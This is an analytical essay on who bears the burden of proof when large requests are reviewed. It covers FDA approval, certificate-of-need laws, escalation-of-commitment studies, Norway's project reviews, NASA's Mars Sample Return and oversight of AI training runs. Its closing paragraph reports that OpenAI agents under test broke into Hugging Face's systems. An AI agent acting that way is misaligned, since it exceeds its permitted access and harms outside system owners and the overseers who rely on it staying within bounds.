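In February 2026 two FDA leaders made one trial plus confirmatory evidence the normal route to approval. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) lists what can count as confirmation, including animal studies, knowledge of how the drug works and results from similar drugs. The FDA issued a revised draft guidance in June, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA issues revised draft guidance on demonstrating substantial evidence of effectiveness* (2026) interprets it as widening the circumstances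 in which one trial would be enough. The company still has to prove its case under the new policy, but in a different and probably easier way.

Critics objected to both the change and how the agency made it. In STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, Patricia Zettler, an expert on FDA law, said that people had already criticised the agency for relying on single trials too often and setting the bar too low. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior officials were worried about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. Prasad and Makary had already argued that biological knowledge can now supply some of the confidence that a second trial used to provide. That is plausible when researchers understand a drug's mechanism well, but much less so when they are guessing at it.

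Drug development already works in tranches, with small groups of volunteers taking a drug before thousands do. Early trials are approved by default, so a company may begin 30 days after submitting its plan unless the FDA orders it to wait. This makes some sense when few people are exposed.

The agency also has a later kind of tranche, called accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early evidence and confirm the benefit afterwards. Withdrawing that approval can be slow if the benefit isn't confirmed. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A larger trial published in 2019 found no benefit, but the agency didn't withdraw approval until 2023, so patients could continue taking the drug for more than three years after the trial was published.

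### Certificate-of-need laws

New York passed the first certificate-of-need law for health care in 1964. At the time, insurers and the government generally reimbursed hospitals for their costs, so a hospital that built too many beds had little reason to worry about the expense and some reason to fill them. Congress passed a law in 1974 to withhold money from states that did not adopt certificate-of-need laws, and nearly every state adopted one. Congress dropped the penalty in 1986, but *Certificate of Need* (Slivinski and Mitchell, 2026), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, counts 39 states that still require a certificate for at least one service. In a few of these states, the requirement covers only ambulances or nursing homes.

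The applicant must prove to state officials that the public needs the new service. Officials usually judge need from population forecasts and how heavily patients use existing facilities. Existing providers can therefore make a competitor less likely to win approval by leaving some of their capacity unused, though Slivinski and Mitchell do not show how often providers do this.

Sometimes the state decides there is no need before anyone can apply. Carolina Public Press' *Fixing NC's troubled hospital approval system* (2026) describes Jay Singleton, a surgeon who has done more than 30,000 eye operations and wanted to perform them at his own clinic for less than the local hospital charged. North Carolina had not found a need for more operating rooms in his county, so he could not seek a certificate, however strong his evidence. He sued in 2020. A panel of judges upheld the law in December 2025,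 and he has appealed.

In most of these states, competitors can object to an application. In Connecticut, three people can force a public hearing by asking for one in writing. An objector may drop its opposition if the newcomer promises to stay out of its territory. Such a deal would normally break antitrust law if the state had not made it possible.

Courtemanche and Garuccio report that from 2019 to 2023, Kentucky denied 16 per cent of unopposed applications that needed a full review and 57 per cent of opposed ones. Decisions took an average of 5.4 months without opposition and 10.2 months with it. Opposition may not have caused the whole difference, because competitors probably choose to fight the applications that threaten them most or look weakest. Kentucky also has a faster route for minor projects, such as moving a facility within a county, in which applicants do not have to show need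 and competitors cannot intervene. The state denied only about 4 per cent of those applications.

Overall approval rates are less informative than they look. Slivinski and Mitchell cite an analysis that found a 51 per cent approval rate in Virginia, while Courtemanche and Garuccio cite another in which seven states, including Virginia, each approved at least 78 per cent of applications. The two analyses must have covered different years or counted applications differently. Approval rates also leave out providers who never applied.

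#### Cost

The evidence on cost is weak. Courtemanche and Garuccio found eight studies of prices, with conflicting results, and none could separate the effect of the laws from other differences between states. Hospitals cannot raise prices freely in any case, because the government sets some and insurers negotiate most of the rest.

Results on total spending also conflict. One study linked the repeal of certificate-of-need laws in four states to a 3 per cent fall in health spending per person, but an older study of several repeals found that hospital spending rose. EconoTimes' *Study Links Certificate-of-Need Repeals to Lower Health Spending* (2026) reports a new estimate that repeal reduced health spending relative to the size of a state's economy by 7.6 per cent. Conover and Bailey (2020) reviewed 90 articles in *Certificate of need laws* and estimated that the laws' costs exceed their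 benefits by about 8 per cent, or $302 million a year, but they called the estimate quite uncertain. The evidence that the laws make hospitals less efficient is somewhat better, because all three studies with stronger designs found this effect.

#### Access

The laws seem to keep new facilities out. In the strongest study, which followed six states that stopped requiring certificates for outpatient surgery centres between 1991 and 2019, the number of centres per person rose by more than 40 per cent overall and by more than 90 per cent in rural areas. Conover and Bailey found sixteen studies in which the laws reduced access to care, nine in which they improved it and two in which they had no effect, though nearly every study defined access differently.

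Hospitals argue that new competitors take the profitable patients and leave them with the emergencies and the uninsured, which would force some hospitals to close. The study of surgery centres found no sign that repeal closed rural hospitals. But its estimate was too imprecise to rule out an increase in closures larger than the average closure rate in the states that repealed their laws, so the hospitals' claim remains unsettled.

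#### Quality

Five of the six better-designed studies of operations that only hospitals perform found that the laws made care worse. Several found fewer deaths after heart bypass surgery once states repealed the laws. But five of seven studies of services that patients can also get outside hospitals found better quality under the laws, perhaps because officials turn away newcomers with poor safety plans. In Pennsylvania, though, deaths after hip and knee replacements fell when the state repealed its law.

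Slivinski and Mitchell are more confident than this. They report that 53 per cent of 448 statistical tests link the laws to a bad outcome and only 12 per cent to a good one, but they give a crude comparison of states the same weight as a careful study of repeal. Courtemanche and Garuccio try to weigh the studies by research design, though the Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in the answer, funded their work.

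#### Protection of incumbents

All fourteen studies that measured operations per hospital found that hospitals performed more of them under certificate-of-need laws, as one would expect if the laws keep competitors away. Yet few studies find that the laws raise hospitals' profits, and the two with stronger designs suggest that they lower them. One explanation is that the laws also stop existing hospitals from expanding. A hospital can therefore gain by opposing its neighbour's application but lose when it has to justify its own.

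The federal government now encourages states to repeal the laws it once promoted. CBS News' *Trump dangles rural health dollars to push states to change hospital laws* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has tied billions of dollars in rural health funding partly to states' commitments to do so. Five states planned changes in 2026, according to HFMA, an association for hospital finance staff, and could lose some of the money if they do not make them.

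### How the two systems differ

| | New drug | New hospital capacity |
|---|---|---|
| What the applicant must show | That the drug works and is safe enough for its use | That the area needs the service |
| Main evidence | Controlled trials | Forecasts and the use of existing facilities |
| Who tests the claim | The agency's reviewers | State officials, often with objections from competitors |
| Harm from a wrong approval | Patients take a useless or dangerous drug | Unused capacity, or weaker finances at existing hospitals |
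| Harm from a wrong refusal | Patients go without a useful drug | Patients travel further, wait longer or go without care |

Drug approval and certificate-of-need review both put the burden of proof on the applicant, but a drug company can meet it by running an experiment. A surgeon cannot run one to show that a county needs another operating room, because need depends on what patients and other providers will do. Rival drug companies can petition the FDA, but they have no right to force a courtroom-style hearing on each other's applications. The burden is also easier to justify for drugs because a bad drug can kill people, while an unnecessary scanner mostly wastes money.

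Requests for troops or factories fall between the two. A requester can often test part of the plan, as a drug company does, but the claim that the effort needs more resources is a forecast, and the people best placed to dispute it may be competing for the same budget. A panel should hear from them because they know where the weaknesses are, but their opposition alone shouldn't delay a decision or raise the standard of proof.

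### The case for putting the burden on the requester

The requester usually has the best information and can produce evidence more easily than anyone else. If the decider had to prove that a request was unsound, the requester could win by saying little. A requester who expects to have to prove the case also has a reason to collect evidence early and drop weak proposals before a panel sees them.

Unequal information can be remedied without moving the burden of proof. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the US Supreme Court left the burden on parents who challenge a school's plan for their disabled child, even though schools know more about the options. According to passages quoted in Wrightslaw's *How Will Schaffer v. Weast Affect You?*, the law already gives parents access to the school's materials and to an independent expert "with the firepower to match the opposition". A panel with its own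 staff and full access to the requester's papers gives a decider similar help, so the argument that the better-informed side should bear the burden is strongest when the panel has neither.

The other argument is that escalation is hard to reverse. A president who refuses to send 100,000 men in March can often send them in June, but bringing them home after they have started fighting is much harder. This makes *L* larger in the formula and raises the threshold. The argument does not apply to every request, since a company can cancel a lease or sell a building. A refusal may also be irreversible if the army loses a city while it waits.

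### The cost of inaction

The main objection is that refusing a request also harms people. Courtemanche and Garuccio describe a study that compared places on either side of state borders and found 6 to 10 per cent more heart attack deaths three years after a state adopted a certificate-of-need law. Another study found fewer deaths from COVID-19 and several other conditions in states that relaxed their rules early in the pandemic. The pandemic result is less certain because other research found that relaxing the rules had no detectable effect on how full hospitals were or on nursing-home capacity, so it is unclear how the change would have saved lives.

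People harmed by a wrong approval are usually easier to identify than people harmed by a wrong refusal or delay. A patient injured by a drug can sue the company and testify to Congress, while someone who died because a useful drug arrived two years late may never have heard of it. Officials who expect blame only for wrong approvals will tend to set the standard of proof too high. Leaders may face the opposite pressure in wartime, when they expect more blame for refusing a general who then loses than for granting a request that achieves nothing.

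If refusing a request would cause harm *C*, the threshold falls to (*L* − *C*) / (*B* + *L*). In the earlier example, a harm of 60 would lower it from 0.75 to 0.6, and the decider would be indifferent between approving and refusing a request that had seemed clearly unwise. "Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?" (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) makes a similar calculation for drugs. It concludes that for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, regulators should accept roughly a one-in-four chance that a useless drug passes its trial, about ten times the usual limit.

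A standard that is too strict also blocks sound requests. If success would gain 100 and failure would lose 100, a request with an 80 per cent chance of success has an expected gain of 60, but a panel that demanded 90 per cent certainty would turn it down. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2011) calls this kind of loss a chilling cost and argues that the best standard balances it against the benefit of deterring harmful acts. The familiar legal standards rest on almost entirely different considerations. Kaplow's *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* extends the analysis to private decisions such as product launches.

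Having to produce evidence can discourage requests even when the standard of proof is modest. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite a 2011 estimate that a North Carolina hospital would pay consultants at least $27,000 for help with an application and a hearing, and up to $300,000 for appeals. A large hospital can afford these costs more easily than a surgeon with one clinic. Inside an army or a company, requiring elaborate proof favours the division with the most analysts, which may not have the best case.

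These objections are good reasons to match the standard of proof to the stakes and to count the harm from refusing, but they do not require moving the burden of proof to the decider. The requester usually knows most about the harm a refusal would do, and also has the most reason to exaggerate it, as Wheeler may have done in February 1968. A panel should ask for evidence of that harm just as it asks for evidence that the plan will work.

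## Do outside reviews lead to better decisions?

A panel can ask for the right evidence and apply a sensible standard of proof without affecting the decision. To show that it improved a decision, we would have to show that the decision changed, that the panel caused the change, and that the result was better than it would otherwise have been. In popular accounts, writers often show that a decision changed and assume the rest, as many do when they credit the Wise Men with changing Johnson's mind.

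The hardest thing to show is that a review improved the result. If a president refuses to send troops, nobody finds out what they would have achieved. If he sends them and they fail, the decision may still have been reasonable, because a plan with an 80 per cent chance of success fails one time in five. Researchers therefore need to compare many decisions, some made with a review and some without.

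### Panels get the hard cases

Comparing the success rates of reviewed and unreviewed requests can mislead because of a selection problem. Decision-makers do not choose at random which requests to send to a panel. Suppose a government receives 100 requests. Eighty are routine, and 80 per cent of them succeed. The other twenty are for efforts in serious trouble, and only 30 per cent of these would succeed without a review. The government sends only these twenty to panels, which raise their success rate to 40 per cent. Reviewed requests then succeed half as often as the others, which makes the panels look harmful even though they helped.

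Selection can also make panels look better than they are. Leaders often call for a review when an effort is at its lowest point. If part of the trouble was bad luck, things will tend to improve anyway, and the panel may get the credit. Someone who has already decided to cut a programme may also convene a panel to share the blame.

The best test of outside reviews would be to choose by lottery which requests get one, but few leaders would agree to that for a war or a large factory. The next best test uses a fixed threshold for review. One large European bank let its loan officers approve some applications alone, but sent those above a certain level of risk to its risk department. Applications just above and just below the threshold were otherwise much alike, and comparing them suggests that the second review cut defaults by more than half. This is good evidence for a second opinion from people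 who are not rewarded for making loans. But the risk department was permanent and reviewed loans every day, whereas the members of a temporary panel may never have reviewed a similar request.

### Staw's experiment and its replications

Much of the case for outside review rests on research into escalation of commitment. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, 240 business students played the financial vice-president of a company with falling earnings. Half of them chose which of two divisions would get an extra $10 million for research and development, and the other half learned that someone else had chosen. All the students then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

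Students who had chosen a division themselves and then seen it fail gave it about $13 million on average. In the other three groups, the chosen division got between about $8 million and $9.5 million on average. Staw concluded that people put more into a failing effort when they are personally responsible for it.

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the exercise with Polish speakers and did not find this effect. They recruited 425 people and kept 365, excluding those who finished suspiciously fast or took very long. Participants gave somewhat more money to a chosen division that was doing well than to one that was doing badly. Having made the first choice themselves made no detectable difference to how much they gave, even after a failure.

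The replication left out a step in which Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing. Białek and colleagues dropped this because Staw's hypothesis did not mention it, and because writing a justification might also help people remember the information. But if people escalate to defend an earlier judgement, having to defend it in writing could be part of the cause. Generals and chief executives have nearly always argued for their plans on paper, so Staw's version may be closer to their situation. The replication also did not check that participants had understood the task, and its sample was better suited to detecting a difference between two groups than to detecting the more complicated pattern Staw had reported.

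A later replication was more favorable to Staw. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (*Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, 2025), which was preregistered, partially supported his conclusions.

The wider literature is also more favourable than the Polish result. Together, more than 160 studies provide strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time. A meta-analysis of 98 measured effects also found that sunk costs influence decisions, but the size of the effect depends on the kind of decision, such as whether to finish a project or use something already paid for. Pooled results can exaggerate an effect if journals prefer to publish positive findings. On balance the tendency seems real, but a panel should not assume that it has influenced a particular leader.

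### New decision-makers and stopping rules

In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) asked senior executives to decide whether to keep selling a new product that was failing. The executives showed a strong bias towards continuing, and the researchers then tested five ways of reducing it.

Better information did not help much, and neither did asking the executives to set their own stopping rule when they launched the product. A stopping rule set for them in advance worked better, and handing the decision to someone new worked slightly better still, but neither removed the bias completely.

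When a decider grants a request in installments, a stopping rule may do little good if the person running the effort writes it. Executives can choose a lenient rule or find a reason why it does not apply. A panel could set the rule before the first installment is spent.

Better information may not improve decisions if leaders judge it in a biased way. In three experiments by Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012), people responsible for a failing choice were biased in how they judged evidence, though not in how they searched for it. If leaders behave similarly, a panel that only gathers more facts will achieve less than one that also tells the leader what the facts mean.

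### When a newcomer escalates too

Someone new to a decision may still share the original decision-maker's opinion. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, argue that responsibility leads people to escalate because it makes them like the chosen option more. In their two experiments, people who had not made the original choice but favoured it reinvested about as much as those who had made it. Responsibility had no further effect once the researchers accounted for these preferences.

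Retired officials who have always supported a war may be as willing to add troops as the general who asks for them, even if they never ran it. Panel members' prior opinions of the effort matter most, and whoever appoints them can ask what those opinions are.

Personal ties may have a similar effect. *Vicarious Entrapment* describes earlier research in which removing personal responsibility reduced escalation. In its own experiments, people who felt a psychological connection to the first decision-maker, for instance because they had been asked to take that person's perspective, put more into that person's failing project. A panel of former defence secretaries might likewise sympathise with the current one because they remember doing the job.

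The benefit of a newcomer may also fade. The replication of Staw's work that FORRT records as mixed tested whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation. The first of its two experiments found no evidence of a lasting effect. A new decision-maker who invests more money becomes responsible for it. The same could happen to a panel that a leader calls back every year, because by the second year it is partly reviewing its own advice.

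Another common proposal is to hold leaders accountable for how they reach a decision, whatever the outcome. An influential 1992 experiment suggested that this reduces escalation, but FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists a 2021 replication that followed the original closely and did not get the same results. The replicators then ran a second experiment in which they made people more strongly accountable. So a charter that requires a careful process may not restrain a leader who does not want to stop.

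### Inside real organisations

Most of these participants were making imaginary decisions, but Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested two of the standard recommendations in a working organisation in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions* (1989). They found conditional support for giving later decisions to someone other than the person who made the first, and no support for making failure less risky for the people running a project.

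McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on Commitment*, studied a bank's commercial loans. When a borrower's prospects get worse, a loan officer may be tempted to lend more in the hope of recovering the original loan. In such cases, the bank monitored the loan officer more closely or gave the borrower to a different one, and both measures reduced this escalation.

The bank's interventions worked on the loans that received them, but also gave lenders a reason to avoid triggering them for the worst loans. Some lenders did not lower a borrower's risk rating when a lower rating would have led the bank to intervene, and they escalated their commitment to these borrowers. McNamara and colleagues call this "intervention avoidance".

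The same could happen with outside panels. A leader who knows that admitting to trouble will bring in a panel may keep sending headquarters cheerful reports for longer. A review triggered by the size of a request is harder to avoid, since the leader would have to ask for less money, and a review on a fixed date is harder still.

None of these studies tested an outside panel of the kind a president might convene. Staw and Boulding compared people who had made the first decision with people who had not, and both groups had the power to decide. The bank's closer monitoring is more like a review, but the monitors worked for the bank. A panel usually just advises the original decider, who stays in charge. This may provide some of the benefit of a new decision-maker, but only if the decider takes the advice seriously, and someone defending an old choice has a reason to dismiss it.

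Outside review also has drawbacks. *Promoting De-Escalation of Commitment*, in the journal *Psychological Science*, points out that external oversight and divided responsibility use substantial resources and can have other bad effects. A company that sends every request to outsiders will lose time, and its managers may stop thinking hard about proposals that someone else will check anyway.

### Norway's compulsory reviews

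In 2000, after a series of cost overruns, Norway's finance ministry began requiring outside reviews of large public projects. The rule originally covered most projects of more than 500 million kroner, but the threshold is now one billion kroner (roughly $100 million), or 300 million for digital projects. Officials cannot choose which of these projects to review, so the scheme avoids much of the selection problem.

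Consultants under contract to the finance ministry carry out two reviews. The earlier one, added in 2005, comes before the cabinet chooses what kind of project to pursue. The ministry that wants the project must compare at least two different solutions with a "zero option" of doing little or nothing. A ministry that wants a bridge, for example, must show what would happen if it kept the ferry. The zero option guards against requests that offer only a choice between two increases. The consultants check the ministry's analysis and make their own estimate of costs and benefits.

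The later review comes just before parliament approves the money. The consultants check the plan and estimate a range of possible costs. Parliament normally sets a budget that the project has about an 85 per cent chance of staying within. The agency building the project gets a lower target, which it has about an even chance of meeting, and needs permission to spend the rest of the budget.

Knut Samset and Gro Holst Volden of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology reported in "Investing for Impact" (2013) that about four-fifths of the first 40 projects under the scheme finished within the approved budget. That is about 32 projects, compared with the 34 (85 per cent) expected if the consultants' estimates were accurate, and chance could easily account for the difference. So the estimates seem to have been about right, which is unusual for large public projects.

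It is less clear how much money the reviews saved. An agency can stay within its budget because it controls its costs or because the budget is generous, and the Norwegian budgets include a reserve by design. Suppose a road will cost 1.1 billion kroner. It would overrun a budget of 1 billion but not one of 1.2 billion, and taxpayers would pay the same either way. A realistic budget is still useful, because parliament may decide against a project once it knows the probable cost.

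There is also no proper comparison group. Researchers can compare the reviewed projects with older ones, but Norwegian agencies may have become better at estimating costs for other reasons, and the older records are patchy. Smaller projects, which were not reviewed, are a poor comparison because they are easier to manage. The finance ministry, which runs the scheme, funded the programme that Samset and Volden worked for. The later review compares the final cost with a budget set late in planning, so it misses any increase while the project was still competing for support.

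Politicians, not the consultants, decide which projects go ahead. The consultants judged that a proposed ship tunnel through the Stad peninsula, on Norway's stormy west coast, would cost more than its benefits were worth, but the government approved it in 2021. Politicians may value safer sailing or a local economy more than the consultants do, and they are entitled to. But because they can overrule the consultants, accurate budgets do not show that Norway is choosing better projects.

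### The Mars Sample Return review

A single case can show how an outside review affects a request, but not how often reviews help. NASA's Perseverance rover has been collecting rock samples on Mars since 2021. NASA and the European Space Agency planned to bring them to Earth in a programme called Mars Sample Return, which needed a lander, a small rocket to lift the samples off the planet and a spacecraft to carry them home.

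NASA had its plan for Mars Sample Return reviewed twice. In 2020 an independent board concluded that the agency was ready to go ahead. The board estimated the cost at $3.8 billion to $4.4 billion and recommended launching later than planned, in 2027 and 2028. By 2023 NASA was requesting $949 million for the next year of the programme, and it convened a second board under Orlando Figueroa, a former head of its Mars programme.

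The second board had about four months. It reported in September 2023 that the programme had begun with an unrealistic budget and schedule and had a "near zero probability" of launching on the planned dates. It put the full cost at $8 billion to $9.6 billion, about twice the first board's estimate, and found no credible plan that NASA could carry out with the money it was likely to get. A launch in 2030 might be possible, but would need more than $1 billion a year for several years. The board still thought the samples were scientifically valuable and did not recommend cancelling the programme.

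NASA's own response team largely confirmed this. In April 2024 the agency said the existing design could cost up to $11 billion and would not return the samples until 2040. Bill Nelson, its administrator, called this too expensive and too slow, and asked companies and NASA centres for alternatives. In January 2025 he announced two possible designs, estimated to cost between $5.8 billion and $7.7 billion, and deferred the choice between them to 2026.

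NASA never made that choice, and the samples are still on Mars. In May 2025 the White House proposed ending the programme. In January 2026 Congress agreed on a budget that did not support it and instead gave $110 million to technology for future Mars missions.

The second board probably helped to change NASA's decision. Seven months after the board's report, NASA publicly acknowledged that it could not meet the dates it had been defending. But in July 2023, two months before the report, a Senate committee had already proposed giving the programme only $300 million and cancelling it unless NASA could keep the total cost to $5.3 billion. Without the board, NASA might have made the same decision after a budget fight, but it would have known less about the true cost.

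Whether the result was better depends on how much the samples are worth. Congress avoided spending billions of dollars on a programme with no workable plan. But in September 2025 NASA scientists reported that one of the rocks has features that ancient microbes might have produced, and they may need laboratories on Earth to find out whether microbes did. A board can check a cost estimate fairly well in four months, but it can't settle how much a country should pay to learn whether there was once life on Mars.

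Independent reviews of the same programme can also differ widely, as these two boards did. The second board could base its estimate on three more years of design work than the first, which reviewed an early plan. Still, anyone who took the first board's approval as proof that the programme was affordable would have been badly wrong.

### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The FDA provides many more cases. It consults committees of outside experts on some of its decisions. The members usually vote in public, so researchers can compare their votes with what the agency did.

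In "Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions" (2019), Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross compared the agency's actions with its committees' recommendations from 2008 to 2015. The agency disagreed with its committees 22 per cent of the time. In about three-quarters of those disagreements, it was more restrictive than the committee, for example by turning down a drug that most members had supported.

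Joseph Daval and colleagues (2023) got a different result in a later count, "Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs". They found that the FDA's action matched the committee's vote 88 per cent of the time from 2010 to 2021. The agency approved 97 per cent of the drugs that committees had supported, but also about a third of those they had voted against. On these figures, when the FDA departed from the advice, it was usually more lenient than the committees.

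The two results do not necessarily conflict. They cover different years and different mixes of questions, and they may treat delays differently. If the FDA turns down a drug that its committee supported, the company can return with more data and win approval two years later. The FDA's first decision then counts as a disagreement with the committee, but its last does not. Counting later approvals also makes the agency look more lenient after a negative vote, because the company may have gathered better evidence since the committee reviewed the drug. Anyone citing the FDA's record should therefore say which decision they are counting.

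### Agreement without influence

An 88 per cent match sounds like strong influence, but some agreement would occur by chance. If a committee supports 70 per cent of drugs and the agency approves 70 per cent, and neither takes any notice of the other or of the evidence, they will still agree on:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

or 58 per cent of drugs.

The committee and the agency's own reviewers read the same evidence. Both will favor a drug that clearly works in two large trials and reject one that does nothing, so they could agree on nearly every drug without the committee changing a single decision. The agency also writes the questions and gives the members its own analysis before they vote, so it may influence the committee too.

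The FDA also chooses which drugs to send to its advisory committees. Committees discussed more than half of the new drugs the agency approved in 2010, but by 2021 the share had fallen to about 6 per cent. Because of this selection, the rate at which the agency and its committees agree could move in the opposite direction from the committees' influence. It could fall if the remaining cases are the difficult ones, or rise if officials avoid asking when they expect an awkward answer.

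A panel can also have influence when the decision-maker ignores it. In November 2020 a committee considered aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Ten members voted that the one favourable trial was not enough to show that the drug worked, none voted that it was, and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June because it removed a protein called amyloid from the brain, which the agency thought was reasonably likely to help patients. Three committee members resigned.

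In 2022 Medicare, the government health insurance programme for older Americans, limited payment for the drug to patients in clinical trials, and in 2024 Biogen gave it up. The committee's public vote may have made it easier for Medicare to limit payment, which a private panel could not have done, although Medicare officials had the same trial results and could have reached that view by themselves. A table of votes and decisions does not show this possible influence and counts the case as a defeat for the committee.

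A panel can also influence a request before it meets. A company that expects hard questions may run a better trial, and a general who expects a review may ask for fewer troops. The panel then approves a sound request and appears to have had no effect. Researchers who study only panels' verdicts could easily miss this influence. To find it, they would have to compare requests from leaders who expected a review with requests from those who did not.

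Comparing what decision-makers intended before hearing the advice with what they decided afterwards would measure its influence much better than the rate of agreement does. For example, if the FDA recorded a provisional decision before each committee meeting, researchers could count how often the final decision differed. This would still miss the effects on companies, and officials might adjust their provisional decisions to look consistent.

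### A single panel of eminent people

The best evidence here concerns bank risk departments, new decision-makers and paid consultants who review projects. They have the time and experience to check details, and most do the same kind of review repeatedly. Retired statesmen may judge politics better, and a president may listen to them more carefully, but none of this research tests whether eminent people give better advice. The Wise Men reversed their advice in less than five months, so their eminence cannot have made them right both times.

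One panel's success would also be weak evidence that panels improve decisions. Suppose large requests turn out well 50 per cent of the time without a panel and 60 per cent with a useful one. A good result is then only 1.2 times as likely if the panel was useful (0.6 / 0.5). Someone who first gave the panel an even chance of being useful should raise that to about 55 per cent after seeing the good result. To detect a difference of this size reliably, a researcher would need nearly 400 decisions with a panel and as many similar ones without, which is more than any president makes about sending more troops.

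To judge whether a single panel made a difference, it is more informative to look at how it reached its verdict than at the eventual outcome. Figueroa's board found that particular launch dates were impossible, which NASA's own engineers could check. If a panel finds an error of this kind that the decision-maker did not know about, and the decision-maker changes the plan because of it, the panel has very likely made a difference. Nobody can separate a panel's judgement from the general mood when it says only that an effort feels hopeless or promising.

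A decision-maker can also make the panel's effect easier to see by writing down, before the panel meets, what they would do without its advice and why. This would take an hour and would give later researchers a record of this, which the notes of most famous panels lack.

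## Who reviews requests for AI computing power and training runs?

Bank risk departments, Norway's consultants and the expert panels that allocate time on public supercomputers all judge similar requests repeatedly. The largest AI training runs get no such outside review, because company executives approve them. In a training run, which often lasts weeks or months, an AI model learns from data or by trial and error, using a great deal of computing power, or compute.

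| Request | Who decides | What outsiders do |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher wants time on a public machine | The body that runs the programme | Experts score the proposal |
| A government agency wants new national capacity | Ministers and legislators | A panel sometimes advises |
| A company wants a larger data centre | Executives, the board and whoever finances it | Local authorities rule on the site, power and pollution |
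| A company wants to start a training run | Executives | Usually nothing before the run starts |

Approving a data centre settles little about the training runs that will happen there. A company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or to train a model with dangerous skills, and when it orders them it may not yet know which it will do.

### Sharing out public compute

EuroHPC, a joint body of the European Union and its partner countries, buys supercomputers and gives researchers and companies time on them. For its larger grants, staff at the computing centre first check whether the applicant's software will run well on the machine. Outside scientists then score the proposal for excellence, for innovation and impact, and for the quality of its plan. A panel ranks the proposals, and EuroHPC grants time from the top of the list down until no time is left.

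An applicant therefore has to make a good case and also beat the other applicants. If a machine has 100 million hours available and applicants with sound proposals request 300 million, the panel must turn down two-thirds of the hours it would otherwise approve. In 2024 the Large AI Grand Challenge, a competition for European AI companies, received 94 proposals, and its four winners shared 8 million hours. The success rate of about 4 per cent shows how scarce the time was, but not how many of the 90 rejected proposals deserved it.

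EuroHPC also grants computing time in stages. A team can get a small allocation to measure how its software performs, then use the results to apply for more. In its scheme for AI companies, requests for up to 50,000 hours on AI chips get a quick check and an answer within days, while larger ones go through a fuller review.

The American equivalent is the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024. By 2025 the foundation said the pilot had connected more than 400 research teams with computing and data. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of applicants.

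Panels of this kind mostly judge scientific value and feasibility. They have much less practice judging whether a model would be dangerous, partly because few public grants are large enough to train a leading model.

### The Future of Compute review

In 2022 the British government asked an independent panel how much computing capacity the country needed. The panel's leader, Zoubin Ghahramani, was both a Cambridge professor and a vice-president of research at Google. In its report of 6 March 2023, the panel recommended more than 3,000 of the most advanced AI chips for researchers as soon as possible, and an exascale computer (one that does a billion billion calculations a second) by 2026.

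Nine days later the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, promised about £900 million for both in his Budget. Governments rarely approve that much spending in nine days, so ministers had probably seen the advice early or already favoured the spending. Ghahramani did not work for the ministers who would pay, but his field would gain if they agreed. The panel could still have been right about the shortage.

In August 2024 the new Labour government in the UK withdrew £800 million for the exascale machine planned for Edinburgh and £500 million for AI research computing. It said its predecessor had promised the money without budgeting for it. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine. Ten months later the same government promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, and its compute roadmap gave 2027 as the date.

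The AI chips arrived sooner, and researchers got more of them than the panel had first asked for. Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol with 5,448 of the chips, opened fully in July 2025. The panel's case for the exascale computer stayed much the same from 2023 to 2025, but the government and its budget changed. Whether advice on multi-year spending is followed may depend on ministers who take office after the panel reports.

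In January 2023, an American task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years for the National AI Research Resource. The pilot opened a year later without that money and relied on existing government computers and donations from companies.

### Who approves a company's compute

Data centres often need the agreement of outsiders. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its Stargate programme in January 2025 with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX, which had to decide whether to invest. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI needed a permit from the county health department for the gas turbines that powered its computers. Neither investors assessing returns nor a health department assessing air pollution has much reason to ask what a model will be able to do.

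The companies' own policies keep decisions about training runs inside the company. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The rules mostly concern release, but a model that reaches "Critical", the highest level of dangerous capability, also needs safeguards during development.

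*All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, lists similar arrangements elsewhere. Google DeepMind sends its plans to internal councils when a model reaches an alert threshold. Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. The trust is the closest of these to an outside panel because its members own no shares in Anthropic, but Anthropic set it up and no regulator relies on its judgment.

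California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act require large developers to assess and disclose risks, but neither requires them to get permission before starting a training run. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under both laws, applies its risk assessments to models the company has released and, in some cases, to those it uses internally. A regulator could therefore learn a lot about a finished model without having had a say in whether the company should train it.

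### The run that OpenAI held until 28 August

In July 2026, during one of OpenAI's own tests, some of its agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI responded by stopping its most advanced models from working on research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, then decided job by job which could resume.

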